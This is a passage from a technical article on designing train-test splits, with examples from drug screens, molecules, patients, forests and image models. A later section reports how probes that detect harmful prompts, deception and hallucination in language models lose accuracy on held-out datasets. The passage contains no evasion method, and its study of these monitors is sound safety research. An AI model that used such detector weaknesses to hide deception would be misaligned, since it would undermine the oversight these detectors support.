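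The similarity measure also needs checking, because chemically or genetically similar interventions may not have similar effects. A small change to a molecule can stop it from binding to its target, and two very different molecules can block the same protein. One check is whether interventions that are close by the chosen measure have similar responses in the training data. A rise in prediction error with distance is a less reliable sign that the measure works, because errors also depend on the size of the effects, as they probably did in the tests by Mao and colleagues.

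## When does the ranking stay the same?

A test that inflates every model's score by about the same amount can still rank the models correctly. The best evidence for this comes from a study of drug compounds, in which different ways of splitting the data produced very different scores but no detectable difference in how well researchers chose a model.

### Fifteen ways to split the same compounds

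*Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance* (Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira, 2026) uses 15 datasets from the drug company Merck. Each dataset covers one property, such as activity against a particular protein, and contains between 2,092 and 49,794 compounds. Merck had set aside the compounds it tested last, about a quarter of each dataset. The paper uses these as an external test, to represent the future compounds that chemists want predictions for.

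The researchers divided the earlier compounds into a training set and an internal test set in 15 ways, which fall into four families:

- A random split, as the baseline.
- Four methods of the Kennard–Stone type, which choose training compounds that evenly cover the range of chemical descriptors. The test compounds then lie between training compounds and are easy to predict. One of these methods, SPXY, also covers the range of measured activities.
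- Three diversity-based methods, which aim to make the test compounds unlike the training compounds.
- Seven clustering methods, four of which hold out whole clusters of similar compounds, while the other three divide each cluster between the two sets.

They trained LightGBM, a model built from many decision trees, on each training set. They then compared its rank correlation on the internal test with that on the later compounds. Rank correlation measures how well a model orders the compounds, on a scale from −1 to 1.

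All 15 methods gave optimistic scores. The median excess was about 0.02 when whole k-means clusters were the test set, about 0.11 for the diversity-based methods and 0.22 for SPXY. In R², the excess was 0.03 for k-means clusters and 0.41 for SPXY. The held-out clusters were at least as different from the training data as the later compounds were, while the Kennard–Stone test sets were much more similar to the training data. Even with k-means clusters, the gap was larger than 0.10 in seven of the 15 datasets, compared with 13 for SPXY.

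The choice of split had much less effect on the trained model's actual performance. On the later compounds, models trained using SPXY and k-means splits differed by only about 0.02 in rank correlation, a tenth of the difference in optimism.

In a second experiment on model selection, the researchers used each split to tune five kinds of model (LightGBM, random forests, nearest neighbours, support vector regression and a penalised linear regression), selected one, and checked whether it was also the best of the five on the later compounds. SPXY, which gave the most inflated scores, was among the best methods for selecting a model, and k-means clusters came last. But the difference between SPXY and k-means was small (about 0.3 standard deviations), and no method was significantly better than any other. With only 150 compounds, the selected model did worse on average than the best alternative,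 whichever split the researchers used.

### Why a wrong score can give the right order

Suppose models A and B have true rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.45 on future compounds. An internal test that adds 0.20 to both gives 0.70 and 0.65, so the scores are far too high but the order is right. If the test adds 0.15 to A and 0.25 to B, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, and B wrongly comes first. The order can reverse only if the extra inflation in the worse model's score exceeds the true difference between the models. This happened with models M and F on the random split.

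In the Merck data, optimism seems to have depended little on the model. When Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira replaced LightGBM with whichever of the five models they had selected, each method's average optimism changed by about 0.01. They conclude that the optimism comes from the choice of test compounds. But they did not report optimism separately for each kind of model, so the five could still differ.

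Chance errors can cancel too. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, treats each outcome as the best possible prediction plus noise. If a model's shortfall is the best possible prediction minus the model's own, its cross-validated squared error has three parts:

error = average noise² + average shortfall² + 2 × average (noise × shortfall)

The first part is the same for every model tested on the same data, but it varies the most from one dataset to another, by an amount proportional to *n*^(−0.5) for *n* measurements. If a model's typical shortfall shrinks as *n*^(−0.4), the second part shrinks as *n*^(−0.8) and the third as *n*^(−0.9). For 10,000 measurements, and ignoring constants, these amounts are 0.01, 0.0006 and 0.0003. This variation therefore hides the shortfall in any single score, but subtracting one model's score from another's removes the first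 part and leaves mostly the true difference.

Wager simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,600 measurements each, in which random forests predicted better than boosted trees, another method that combines many decision trees. The two methods' cross-validated errors had almost identical distributions across the simulations, but within each dataset the forests consistently had the lower error.

This result does not justify a random split when the goal is to predict new interventions, because Wager assumes that the measurements are independent and that future ones come from the same distribution. Under those conditions, the noise shared by the models cancels when they are compared. A lookup table's advantage on drugs in its training data is not shared, so it remains in the comparison.

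Cross-validation also has difficulty distinguishing between nearly identical models, such as the best model and a slightly overfitted version of it (*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, 2025). In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) studied two lasso regressions with slightly different penalties. Cross-validation gave accurate confidence intervals for the error of a single lasso, but its intervals for the difference between the two missed the true value far too often. More data did not solve the problem, because the two regressions become so similar that their difference depends heavily on exactly which measurements were used for training.

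### Does having one row per compound explain the result?

In many of the reversals described earlier, one model gained from repeated measurements of the same drug. The Merck datasets appear to have only one row per compound. Each dataset covers a single property, and Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira give its size as a number of compounds, but they do not explicitly rule out duplicates.

If each compound has one row, a random split already holds out whole compounds. None of the five models in the study could use identity information, so the study lacked the main cause of ranking reversals between random and held-out-intervention splits.

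This can only be part of the explanation, because Shen and colleagues found that, for drug interactions, rankings also change between different sets of new drugs. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*. They removed duplicate molecules from eight datasets and trained 14 models on each. Three models used chemical fingerprints, and the other 11 were graph neural networks, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input. Six of these networks had been pretrained on other molecules.

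The table gives the average AUROC of each group on one dataset, which records whether a molecule blocks hERG, an ion channel in the heart.

| Test molecules | Fingerprint models | Graph networks | Pretrained graph networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| New scaffolds | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| New k-means clusters | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| New UMAP clusters | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
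| Lo-Hi split | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

UMAP compresses each fingerprint to two numbers before clustering, and the Lo-Hi split removes every close pair between training and test molecules. The fingerprint models lead on random molecules and new scaffolds but trail on the three harder tests. The difference on k-means clusters is within the variation between repeats, while the differences on the UMAP and Lo-Hi splits are more convincing. The ranking can therefore reverse without any identity information, but it does not reverse in every dataset. On molecules tested against HIV, the fingerprint models led the graph networks that were not pretrained by 0.81 to 0.79 on a random split and by 0.66 to 0.57 on the Lo-Hi split.

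The ranking probably stayed the same under the scaffold split because that split hardly differs from a random one. Fooladi and colleagues found fewer than two molecules per scaffold on average, so similar molecules still ended up in both the training and test sets. Reimer, Do and Green (2026) conclude in *Chemical space separation* that scaffold and UMAP splits are both closer to random than researchers assume. But the effect of a scaffold split depends on the data. In *WelQrate* (2024), complex graph models did better than simpler models on a random split but lost most of this advantage on new scaffolds.

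Fooladi and colleagues also report how closely scores on familiar kinds of molecules track scores on new ones. The correlation is about 0.94 for scaffold splits, 0.4 to 0.6 for k-means clusters and about 0.2 for Lo-Hi. These figures are limited evidence about model rankings because they pool eight datasets of unequal difficulty. A correlation can be high simply because the same datasets are easy in both tests, just as drug potency can dominate a correlation pooled over drugs. Within single datasets, Fooladi and colleagues found positive, negligible and negative correlations under a split that maximises dissimilarity.

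The Merck study may also be limited by its model selection, which the methods section describes as cross-validation inside the training set. If the internal test set played no part in that selection, the split could affect which model was chosen only by changing the training compounds. In that case, the result would not show whether random and clustered test sets rank the five models in the same order.

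Merck did not release the chemical structures, so Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira could not test scaffold splits. For most of the clustering methods, they used ten clusters whatever the size of the dataset. A test set with a fifth of the compounds contains only about two of these clusters, and the result may depend on which two. Their significance test was also conservative. It compared 105 pairs of methods and counted two methods as different only if their average ranks, out of 15, differed by more than 5.5 places, so it could easily have missed a real but moderate difference.

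Other evidence suggests that the split can affect which model is selected. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites work on 60 cancer cell line datasets in which scaffold splits gave higher scores than UMAP splits and could lead researchers to choose a worse model. Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira suggest that researchers who care most about selecting a model could choose it with a Kennard–Stone split and then estimate its performance with held-out clusters, though their results support the second step much better than the first.

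### Choosing a model for new cancers

Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024), in *Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection*, found that the model with the best score on familiar data was usually a sound choice for new data. Their models used a sample's gene activity to predict whether a particular cancer gene was mutated, and the data covered 9,074 tumour samples and 1,402 cell lines. The test data came from new contexts, not new interventions, but choosing a model raises the same problem.

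For each gene, they fitted lasso models with a wide range of penalties and compared two rules for choosing among them. The first rule selects the model with the best score on held-out samples from the same source. The second selects the most strongly penalised model whose score is within one standard error of the best. Many statisticians prefer the second rule because ordinary cross-validation tends to choose models that are slightly too complex. Models chosen by the first rule typically used about 100 genes, and those chosen by the second about ten.

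| Training data | New data | Best model won | Smaller model won | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Cell lines | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| Cell lines | Tumours | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| All cancer types but one | The missing type | 135 | 130 | 26 |

The first two rows show numbers of genes, and the third shows the number of combinations of a gene and a cancer type. None of the differences was significant. The smaller models had no general advantage, even though scores usually fell when models trained on cell lines were used to predict tumours. The result was similar for neural networks.

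This result differs from the earlier example, in which a random split favoured 25 descriptors over two because the extra descriptors helped to recognise familiar drugs. Crawford and colleagues removed tumours that had been sampled at more than one site, so a model would have gained little from recognising a tumour.

The study compares penalties within one type of model, so it does not show that the ranking of very different models would also carry over. It also does not measure how much worse the chosen model was than the best one for the new data. The better rule for choosing a model varied by case. For the gene *PIK3CA*, the smaller model was better on cell lines, but the best-scoring model was better on rectal cancer. For *NF1*, the best-scoring model was better on cell lines and the smaller one on uterine cancer.

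### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that rankings carry over to new data comes from image recognition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how researchers recreated the test data for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models scored about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of images, including satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. The correlation held across model architectures, settings and amounts of training data, but it was weaker for some artificially altered images and for a set of tissue images.

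The best model can change even when the correlation is strong. If the models' accuracies range from 50 to 95 percent, two models at 94 and 95 percent can swap ranks with almost no effect on the correlation.

Later work found cases where the relation reverses. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. Researchers who select models on familiar data will then miss the ones that do best on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the reversal can happen because models memorise wrong labels in data with many irrelevant features. More training data can make this worse.

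Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that pooling different kinds of test images can create the positive correlation. They searched standard test sets for groups of images in which the correlation fails. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set, and within them the models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Because the search was designed to find such groups, their size is more informative than the fact that they exist. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the correlation to the choice of benchmarks, many of which omit the changes that would make a misleading shortcut harmful.

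Recent comparisons give mixed results. *RehearsalBench* (2026) ranks 12 AI models by how well they forecast the effects of changes to a company. Its ranking correlated at 0.92 with the models' ranking on real changes (95 percent interval 0.50 to 0.92). The same five models led both rankings, but one fell from second to fifth because several scores were almost tied. *SHELF* (2026), an artificial benchmark for sorting texts by subject, also ranked 24 models in much the same order as two collections of real texts did.

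Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, found that how well a ranking held up depended on the new dataset. They trained 11 image models on pictures from camera capsules swallowed by patients in Norway. The models' ranking on the Norwegian data had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking on German data but only 0.19 with their ranking on Indian data. The top model stayed first on the German data but came fifth on the Indian data. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 11 models, and the rankings from two parts of the Norwegian data had a correlation of only 0.57.

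### When to expect a reversal

Two models are most likely to swap ranks between a random split and held-out interventions when the data contain repeated measurements of the same interventions and one model can use them much better than the other. A swap is much less likely when each intervention has only one row, or when neither model can use the repeats.

When each intervention has only one row, the main risk is that new interventions resemble the training data much less than the test interventions did. Models that rely on having very similar interventions in the training data can then lose their lead, as the fingerprint models did on hERG.

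When the test design changes, the scores of two versions of one model with the same inputs tend to rise or fall together, so their ranking usually stays the same unless one is flexible enough to memorise the training interventions. The ranking is more likely to change when the models use different information, such as identity labels, chemical structure or written descriptions of drugs.

A model with a large lead on a random split can stay ahead on held-out interventions even if the random split overstates its performance moderately more than the other model's. When two models are nearly tied, their order may change even between two random splits of the same data, so a reversal on held-out interventions is weak evidence that the test design caused it, unless the reversal recurs across many sets of held-out interventions.

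## Does the same problem arise with patients, places and AI classifiers?

Random splits also overstate how well models work for new patients, unsampled regions and unfamiliar collections of text. The main studies of patients and places each test one kind of model, so they can show that scores fall but not whether rankings change. Studies of AI classifiers compare several models on the same data, and some rankings changed.

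### Patients: splitting by recording or by person

Phones and wearable sensors can record the same person hundreds of times, so each person is a group. Medical researchers call a random split of the recordings "record-wise" and a split that keeps each person's recordings together "subject-wise".

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared record-wise and subject-wise cross-validation on data from 30 people who carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. They used a random forest to recognise the activity in each of 10,299 recordings, which were 2.56 seconds long. With record-wise cross-validation, the error was about 2 percent whether the data came from two people or 30. With subject-wise cross-validation, it fell from 27 percent with two people to about 7 percent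 with 30.

The 27 percent is partly due to a tiny training set, because a model tested on one of two people has trained only on the other. With 30 people and 30 folds, the model trains on 29 people, so training set size explains little of the remaining gap between 7 and 2 percent.

A random split leaks how each person walks or climbs stairs, which corresponds to the interaction between a drug and a cell line. The person's identity alone does not reveal the activity, because everyone did all six. The leak is worse in diagnosis, where every recording of a person has the same correct answer, so a model can give that answer by recognising the person, without using any signs of the disease.

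Saeb and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary people, each with a constant walking speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. One simple rule copies the diagnosis of the training recording with the closest speed, and another diagnoses Parkinson's in anyone slower than 0.5 metres per second. The first rule is more accurate when the test recordings come from people in the training data, but the second is more accurate on new people.

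| Rule | Accuracy, record-wise | Accuracy, one person left out |
|---|---|---|
| Closest recording | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed cut-off | 50% | 50% |

When a person is left out, the closest remaining speed always belongs to someone with the opposite diagnosis. Neither rule can diagnose a new patient, but the first one looks perfect under the record-wise split.

To find out which split gives the right error, Saeb and colleagues simulated between 4 and 32 people, half of them ill, with 100 recordings each. They tested the trained models on ten new people. The subject-wise error was close to the error on these new people, while the record-wise error was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of simulated people grew, because individuals became harder to tell apart.

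They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 split the data by recording. The median error was 5.6 percent in those papers and 13 percent in the papers that split by person. The papers predicted different outcomes, so the choice of split may not explain the whole difference.

### Can holding out people mislead?

Max Little, who reviewed the paper before publication, thought its advice was too simple. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) contains his objections, the views of a second reviewer (Gaël Varoquaux) and a reply from the original team.

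Little proposes a model in which each person's recordings form a cluster but are otherwise independent. Under this model, a random split gives training and test sets with the same distribution. Leaving out a person does not, because that person's cluster is then missing from training, so the predictive model may underfit. Little supports this with data from speech tests of people with Parkinson's. For one feature, every person's values were distributed significantly differently from everyone else's, yet the average correlation between a person's successive recordings was only 0.06.

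That correlation doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't depend on each person's average. If one person's values vary randomly around 10 and another's around 20, successive recordings from each are uncorrelated, but a single recording may be enough to tell the two people apart. This constant difference is the group effect *b* in the earlier statistical model. In addition, Little's model justifies a random split only if future recordings come from the same people. If they come from new patients, the predictive model has to handle the mismatch, since the next patient will also differ from everyone in the study.

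Varoquaux also recommends keeping all of a person's recordings in the same set if the model is for new patients. For a prognosis based on a patient's own history, the same person should appear in both sets. Saeb and colleagues add in their reply that a random split is still wrong for prognosis, because it lets the model learn from later recordings to predict earlier ones. The split should be by time instead.

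Little's other objections are stronger. A subject-wise split removes only the advantage of recognising individuals. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model that detects only age will still do well on people it has never seen. Leaving out one person at a time also gives an imprecise estimate when a study has few participants and they differ widely. Varoquaux recommends test sets of 10 to 20 percent of the data for this reason. Saeb and colleagues agree that even a subject-wise split can give overly optimistic results, because the developers have usually seen the test participants' data while designing the model.

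Little suggests running both splits and treating an unexpected difference as a sign that the model is recognising individuals. This is good advice because the comparison exposes the problem even when nobody suspected it.

Studies still differ in whether they keep each person's data together when splitting it. The review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* found that 30.9 percent of studies used k-fold cross-validation and 8.79 percent left out one subject at a time, although some of the k-fold studies may also have kept each person's data in a single fold. Another review, *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, describes two studies that pooled observations from all participants and split them at random, and one that left out one participant at a time. A fourth study did not report whether it kept each participant's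 data together. Ranking these models by their published scores would favour the ones that had an easier test.

### Places: random or spatial cross-validation

Field crews can measure only a small part of a large forest, so ecologists train models to predict the rest from satellite images and environmental data. The group here is a neighbourhood, because nearby plots tend to have similar soil, climate and history. Inputs that vary slowly across the landscape, such as rainfall, roughly indicate a plot's location, so a flexible model can use them to reproduce the values of neighbouring plots without learning what determines those values.

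Spatial cross-validation prevents this by holding out whole blocks of land, or by removing the training plots within a set distance of each test plot. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, applied it to a model of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. They trained a random forest on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. The model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in biomass on a random split, but explained almost none with spatial cross-validation.

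Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) object to this approach in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. When the mapped area already contains sampled plots, most locations have plots nearby, so a test that removes those plots is harder than the real task. In their experiment with biomass maps, random cross-validation came closer to the true error than spatial cross-validation did. Random cross-validation was too optimistic when the plots were strongly clustered, but even then it was less biased than spatial cross-validation.

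The two positions are compatible, because the right test depends on how far the locations to be mapped are from the sampled plots. Suppose biomass has a variance of 4 and measurement noise a variance of 1. True biomass at two places has a correlation of 0.9 at 5 km apart and 0.4 at 50 km. Model N predicts from the nearest plot, giving more distant plots less weight. With the best weight, its expected squared error is 5 − 16ρ²/5, where ρ is the correlation. Model F uses only satellite data and has an expected squared error of 3 everywhere.

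| Distance to nearest training plot | Error, N | Error, F |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.41 | 3 |
| 50 km | 4.49 | 3 |

If researchers scatter plots at random over the whole forest, so that a typical location is 5 km from the nearest plot, a randomly chosen test plot is also about 5 km from the nearest training plot. A random split then correctly favours N, whereas a spatial test with a 50 km gap would wrongly favour F.

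If the plots instead form tight clusters, with neighbours 5 km apart but a typical location 50 km from the nearest cluster, a random split still gives N an error of 2.41. N's error over most of the map is 4.49, so F is the better model here, as the spatial test shows.

Global maps are often closer to the clustered case. In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) point out that the field data used to make such maps tend to come from a few well-studied regions. They recommend restricting a map to areas where conditions resemble the training data, because the cross-validated error does not apply elsewhere.

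Wadoux and colleagues prefer to avoid the choice by drawing a separate set of test plots at random from the whole area to be mapped. The average error on those plots is an unbiased estimate of the map's average error, even if neighbouring plots are strongly correlated. This method requires new fieldwork, which may be impossible in remote regions, and the estimate does not apply to predictions for a different forest.

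Ploton and colleagues tested one kind of model, so their result doesn't show whether rankings of real biomass models reverse. The example shows how rankings could reverse if some models depend on nearby plots more than others do.

### AI classifiers: leaving out a whole dataset

Developers use classifiers to flag harmful requests to a large language model, or deceptive or false answers from it. Many of these classifiers are probes, simple models (often logistic regressions) that take the language model's internal activations as input. Researchers commonly train them on several public datasets combined. Here, each dataset is a group, because its texts share a source, format and style.

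In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and merged two of the datasets, leaving 17. Fomin trained probes on four language models and measured their AUROC with random five-fold cross-validation and with leave-one-dataset-out testing.

| Language model | Random folds | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
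| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The Llama probe ranks last with random folds but second when a whole dataset is left out. The four probes score almost the same with random folds, but on the left-out datasets Llama scores 0.067 higher than the better Qwen model. Fomin chose each language model's layer by its accuracy on the left-out datasets, so the scores in the last column are probably a little too high.

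Part of the fall arises because six datasets contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to classify its prompts. But in five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training.

A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 89.1 percent accuracy from the activations and 96.6 percent from features extracted from them, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. A probe could therefore use dataset identity, but this doesn't show that it does. Fomin found 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUROC by only about 0.001. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, so those directions also carry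 information about harmfulness.

Some of the measured drop may also arise because the AUROC in the last column is calculated from the pooled predictions of 17 separately trained probes. The best threshold for calling a prompt harmful ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A probe could rank the prompts within a dataset well and still lower the pooled AUROC if its scores were all too high or too low.

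### Rankings of deception and hallucination detectors

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report a clearer change in ranking. They trained five probes on the same language model for each of three behaviours: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false claim. Some probes used logistic regression, and others used the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The probes also differed in whether they used only the last token (a word or part of a word) or combined all tokens.

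| Behaviour and probe | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Deception: logistic, all tokens averaged | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| Deception: logistic, last token | 0.996 | 0.571 |
| Deception: difference of averages, last token | 0.948 | 0.696 |
| High stakes: logistic, learned weights for tokens | 0.996 | 0.755 |
| High stakes: logistic, all tokens averaged | 0.993 | 0.774 |

The difference-of-averages probe in the third row was the worst of the five deception probes on the original dataset and the second best on new ones. The top two probes for high-stakes situations also swapped places, but by small margins. For sycophancy, the same three probes ranked highest on both tests. The sycophancy test was milder, though, because the new data kept the template of the training data and changed only the subject, to arithmetic.

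*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) introduces a method for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model). The method beat an ordinary linear probe in most tests on familiar datasets. When the researchers trained on two datasets and tested on a third, it had a clear lead on only one of the three held-out datasets.

Pooled scores can also be misleading about what a hallucination detector has learned, as they were for cancer drugs. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a dataset with three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. One language model hallucinated in 86 percent of its data-to-text answers but in about half of the others. A rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other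 answer correct had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, scored 0.73 overall but 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks.

Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on this dataset and tested them on a different one. Of the five detectors, a logistic regression had scored highest on the original data, at 0.80, but on the new data all five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. The ranking changed, but the scores were so close to chance that the change means little.

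A probe can score poorly on a new dataset even when the activations contain the information it needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 for a deception probe applied to three new datasets. Probes trained on those datasets themselves reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 in cross-validation, so the activations contained information that the first probe had not learned to use from its original training data.

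More varied training data can help. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood they were trained on, while one scored 0.28 on other kinds, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, but this does not show how it would handle a new kind.

### Which unit will be new?

A grouped split can still group by the wrong variable. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception data from 306 facts and held out a fifth of them, so no probe could succeed by memorizing the test facts. The scores were still nearly perfect, because the training and test examples had the same format. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for a lie detector trained on one of three subjects (geography, science and history) and tested on the others. This is good evidence that the detector works on new subjects, but the researchers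 left testing on new formats to future work.

Even a whole dataset may be too little to hold out. Fomin left out entire categories of prompt as well as single datasets. For direct requests for harmful content, the share detected fell from 71.1 percent with one dataset left out to 44.6 percent with the whole category left out. That category consists of two similar datasets, so when only one is left out, the probe can still learn from the other, much as a model can learn from the close relatives of a held-out drug. For the other two categories of harmful prompt that Fomin compared, the further fall was about one percentage point.

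If a classifier will receive familiar kinds of request from a new source, leaving out one dataset matches its intended use more closely. If the kinds of request will also be new, the test should leave out the whole category. Medical data have a similar structure, with patients grouped by site. Varoquaux describes a study of brain images from several sites that tested whether a diagnosis would carry over to a new site. The researchers held out whole sites, because holding out individual patients would have left every site in the training data.

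Holding out larger units, such as whole datasets, leaves fewer independent tests. Fomin's 95 percent confidence interval for the Llama probe, 0.911 to 0.915, treats all 105,000 prompts as independent. But the prompts come from only 17 datasets, so an estimate of the probe's performance on new datasets has a sample size of 17. Its accuracy on left-out datasets ranged from 42.8 to 99.6 percent, so the average of 80.6 percent has a standard error of about 4 points.

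## How should a comparison be designed and reported?

The right test design depends on what will be new when someone uses the model, so researchers should settle that before they split any data. They can do this by writing the intended use in one sentence, such as "The model will predict how untested compounds affect the 50 cell lines already in the screen." In this example, the compounds are new and the cell lines are known, so the test set should hold out whole compounds.

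### Fixing the groups and the test interventions

Every measurement of a compound needs the same group label, whatever the dose. Databases often list one drug under several names, so the same drug could end up on both sides of the split. Bernett and colleagues matched drug names to identifiers from PubChem, a public chemical database, which helps prevent this. If future compounds will come from new chemical families, the groups should be families, and one of the similarity splits described earlier can define them.

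When a measurement involves two drugs, holding out one drug means removing every pair that contains it from the training data. A single group label per measurement can't identify both drugs, so researchers have to list the training and test measurements for each round themselves.

Researchers should choose the test interventions, and the rules for excluding any, before they see results. Choosing afterwards can inflate the reported score. *Model validation in machine learning* calculates the size of this effect when the choice is between models. If 50 models all have a true accuracy of 86 percent and make independent errors on the same 200 test cases, the best score among them will be 91.2 percent on average. Picking the most favourable of several test sets also inflates the score, as happened with the published score of PASO.

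Excluding data can also make a test easier. DrEvalPy, the software behind DrEval, offers versions of the CTRPv2 screen without the drugs that had little effect on any cell line. Requiring at least 15 reproducible responses per drug leaves 477 of 546 drugs. The manual warns that scores on new drugs are optimistic when inactive drugs are removed, so the test should include them.

### Leave-one-group-out or grouped k-fold?

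Both designs test every intervention once, but they leave different numbers of interventions for training, which can change the ranking. Suppose the earlier model F has 10 descriptors and the laboratory has tested 30 interventions. The table gives the expected squared errors on new interventions, including the small error M makes in estimating the overall mean.

| Design | Training interventions per round | Error, F | Error, M |
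|---|---|---|---|
| Two folds | 15 | 8.63 | 5.28 |
| Five folds | 24 | 4.73 | 5.18 |
| Ten folds | 27 | 4.41 | 5.16 |
| Leave-one-group-out | 29 | 4.25 | 5.15 |
| Final model, trained on everything | 30 | 4.18 | 5.14 |

F will be the better model once both train on all 30 interventions, but M looks much better with two folds. Leave-one-group-out gives the estimates closest to the errors of the final models.

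Statisticians disagree about whether leaving out one case at a time (leave-one-out) gives a noisier estimate than using fewer folds. The guide to the Python library scikit-learn says that it often does and recommends five or ten folds. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that the main part of the variance does not depend on the number of folds, and that leave-one-out usually has the smallest variance overall. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the score depends only to a limited degree on particular combinations of them. The result should also hold for interventions if they are independent and each counts as one observation.

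A simulation in *Model validation in machine learning* suggests that the model determines whether leave-one-out or ten-fold cross-validation gives a less variable accuracy estimate. Across 100 artificial datasets of 80 cases each, the estimate for a stable linear classifier had a standard deviation of 5.5 points with leave-one-out and 6.0 with ten folds. For an unpruned decision tree, which can change completely when one case is removed, the standard deviation was 8.8 points with leave-one-out and 7.5 with ten folds.

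Leave-one-group-out has another weakness when researchers pool the predictions and calculate a correlation. Removing a drug with high average survival lowers the average of the remaining drugs. In the four-drug example, average survival is 20, 50, 82 and 40 percent for drugs A to D. Predicting each from the mean of the other three gives 57.3, 47.3, 36.7 and 50.7 percent. The drug with the lowest survival gets the highest prediction, and the correlation between predicted and actual survival across drugs is exactly −1.

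*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that this effect penalises any model whose predictions stay close to the training average and can bias tuning against strong regularisation. The paper proposes rebalancing the training sets. Scoring by squared error, or calculating correlations within each drug, avoids the most misleading results.

Computing time matters most in large screens. Leave-one-group-out needs 12 rounds of training for 12 drugs but 545 for CTRPv2, before any tuning. The method is a sensible default for a few dozen interventions. With hundreds, grouped ten-fold cross-validation gives up little training data and takes far less computation. Researchers can repeat it with different folds to see how much the results depend on which interventions are grouped together.

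### Interventions with unequal numbers of measurements

Suppose one drug has 900 measurements and nine others have 100 each. Model A's average error is 1 on the first drug and 3 on each of the others. Model B's is 2 on the first drug and 2.5 on each of the others.

| Average | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Over all measurements | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Over drugs, each counted once | 2.80 | 2.45 |

Model A looks better only because half the measurements come from one drug. To estimate the error on the next new drug, researchers should give each drug equal weight. Averaging over measurements makes sense only if future interventions will have similarly unequal numbers of measurements and every measurement matters equally.

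Unequal group sizes also affect the folds. By default, scikit-learn's grouped k-fold is designed to balance the number of measurements across folds. With these ten drugs and two folds, it would put the large drug in a fold by itself, so the model would train on only that drug in one round. The shuffle option, added in version 1.6 according to scikit-learn's *GroupKFold* reference, instead puts about the same number of drugs in each fold.

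### Tuning without the test interventions

Tuning needs its own split inside the training data, and that inner split must also hold out whole interventions. Tuning on a random inner split tends to produce settings that are too flexible for new interventions, as in the earlier example with 25 descriptors. The outer test would measure the resulting poor performance correctly, but it would underrate a model that could have done much better with other settings. Hornung and colleagues note that most studies consider grouped cross-validation only for estimating the final error, not for tuning.

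The full procedure is as follows.

```
divide the interventions into outer folds
for each outer fold:
    test  = every measurement of the interventions in this fold
    train = all other measurements
    for each model:
        for each candidate setting:
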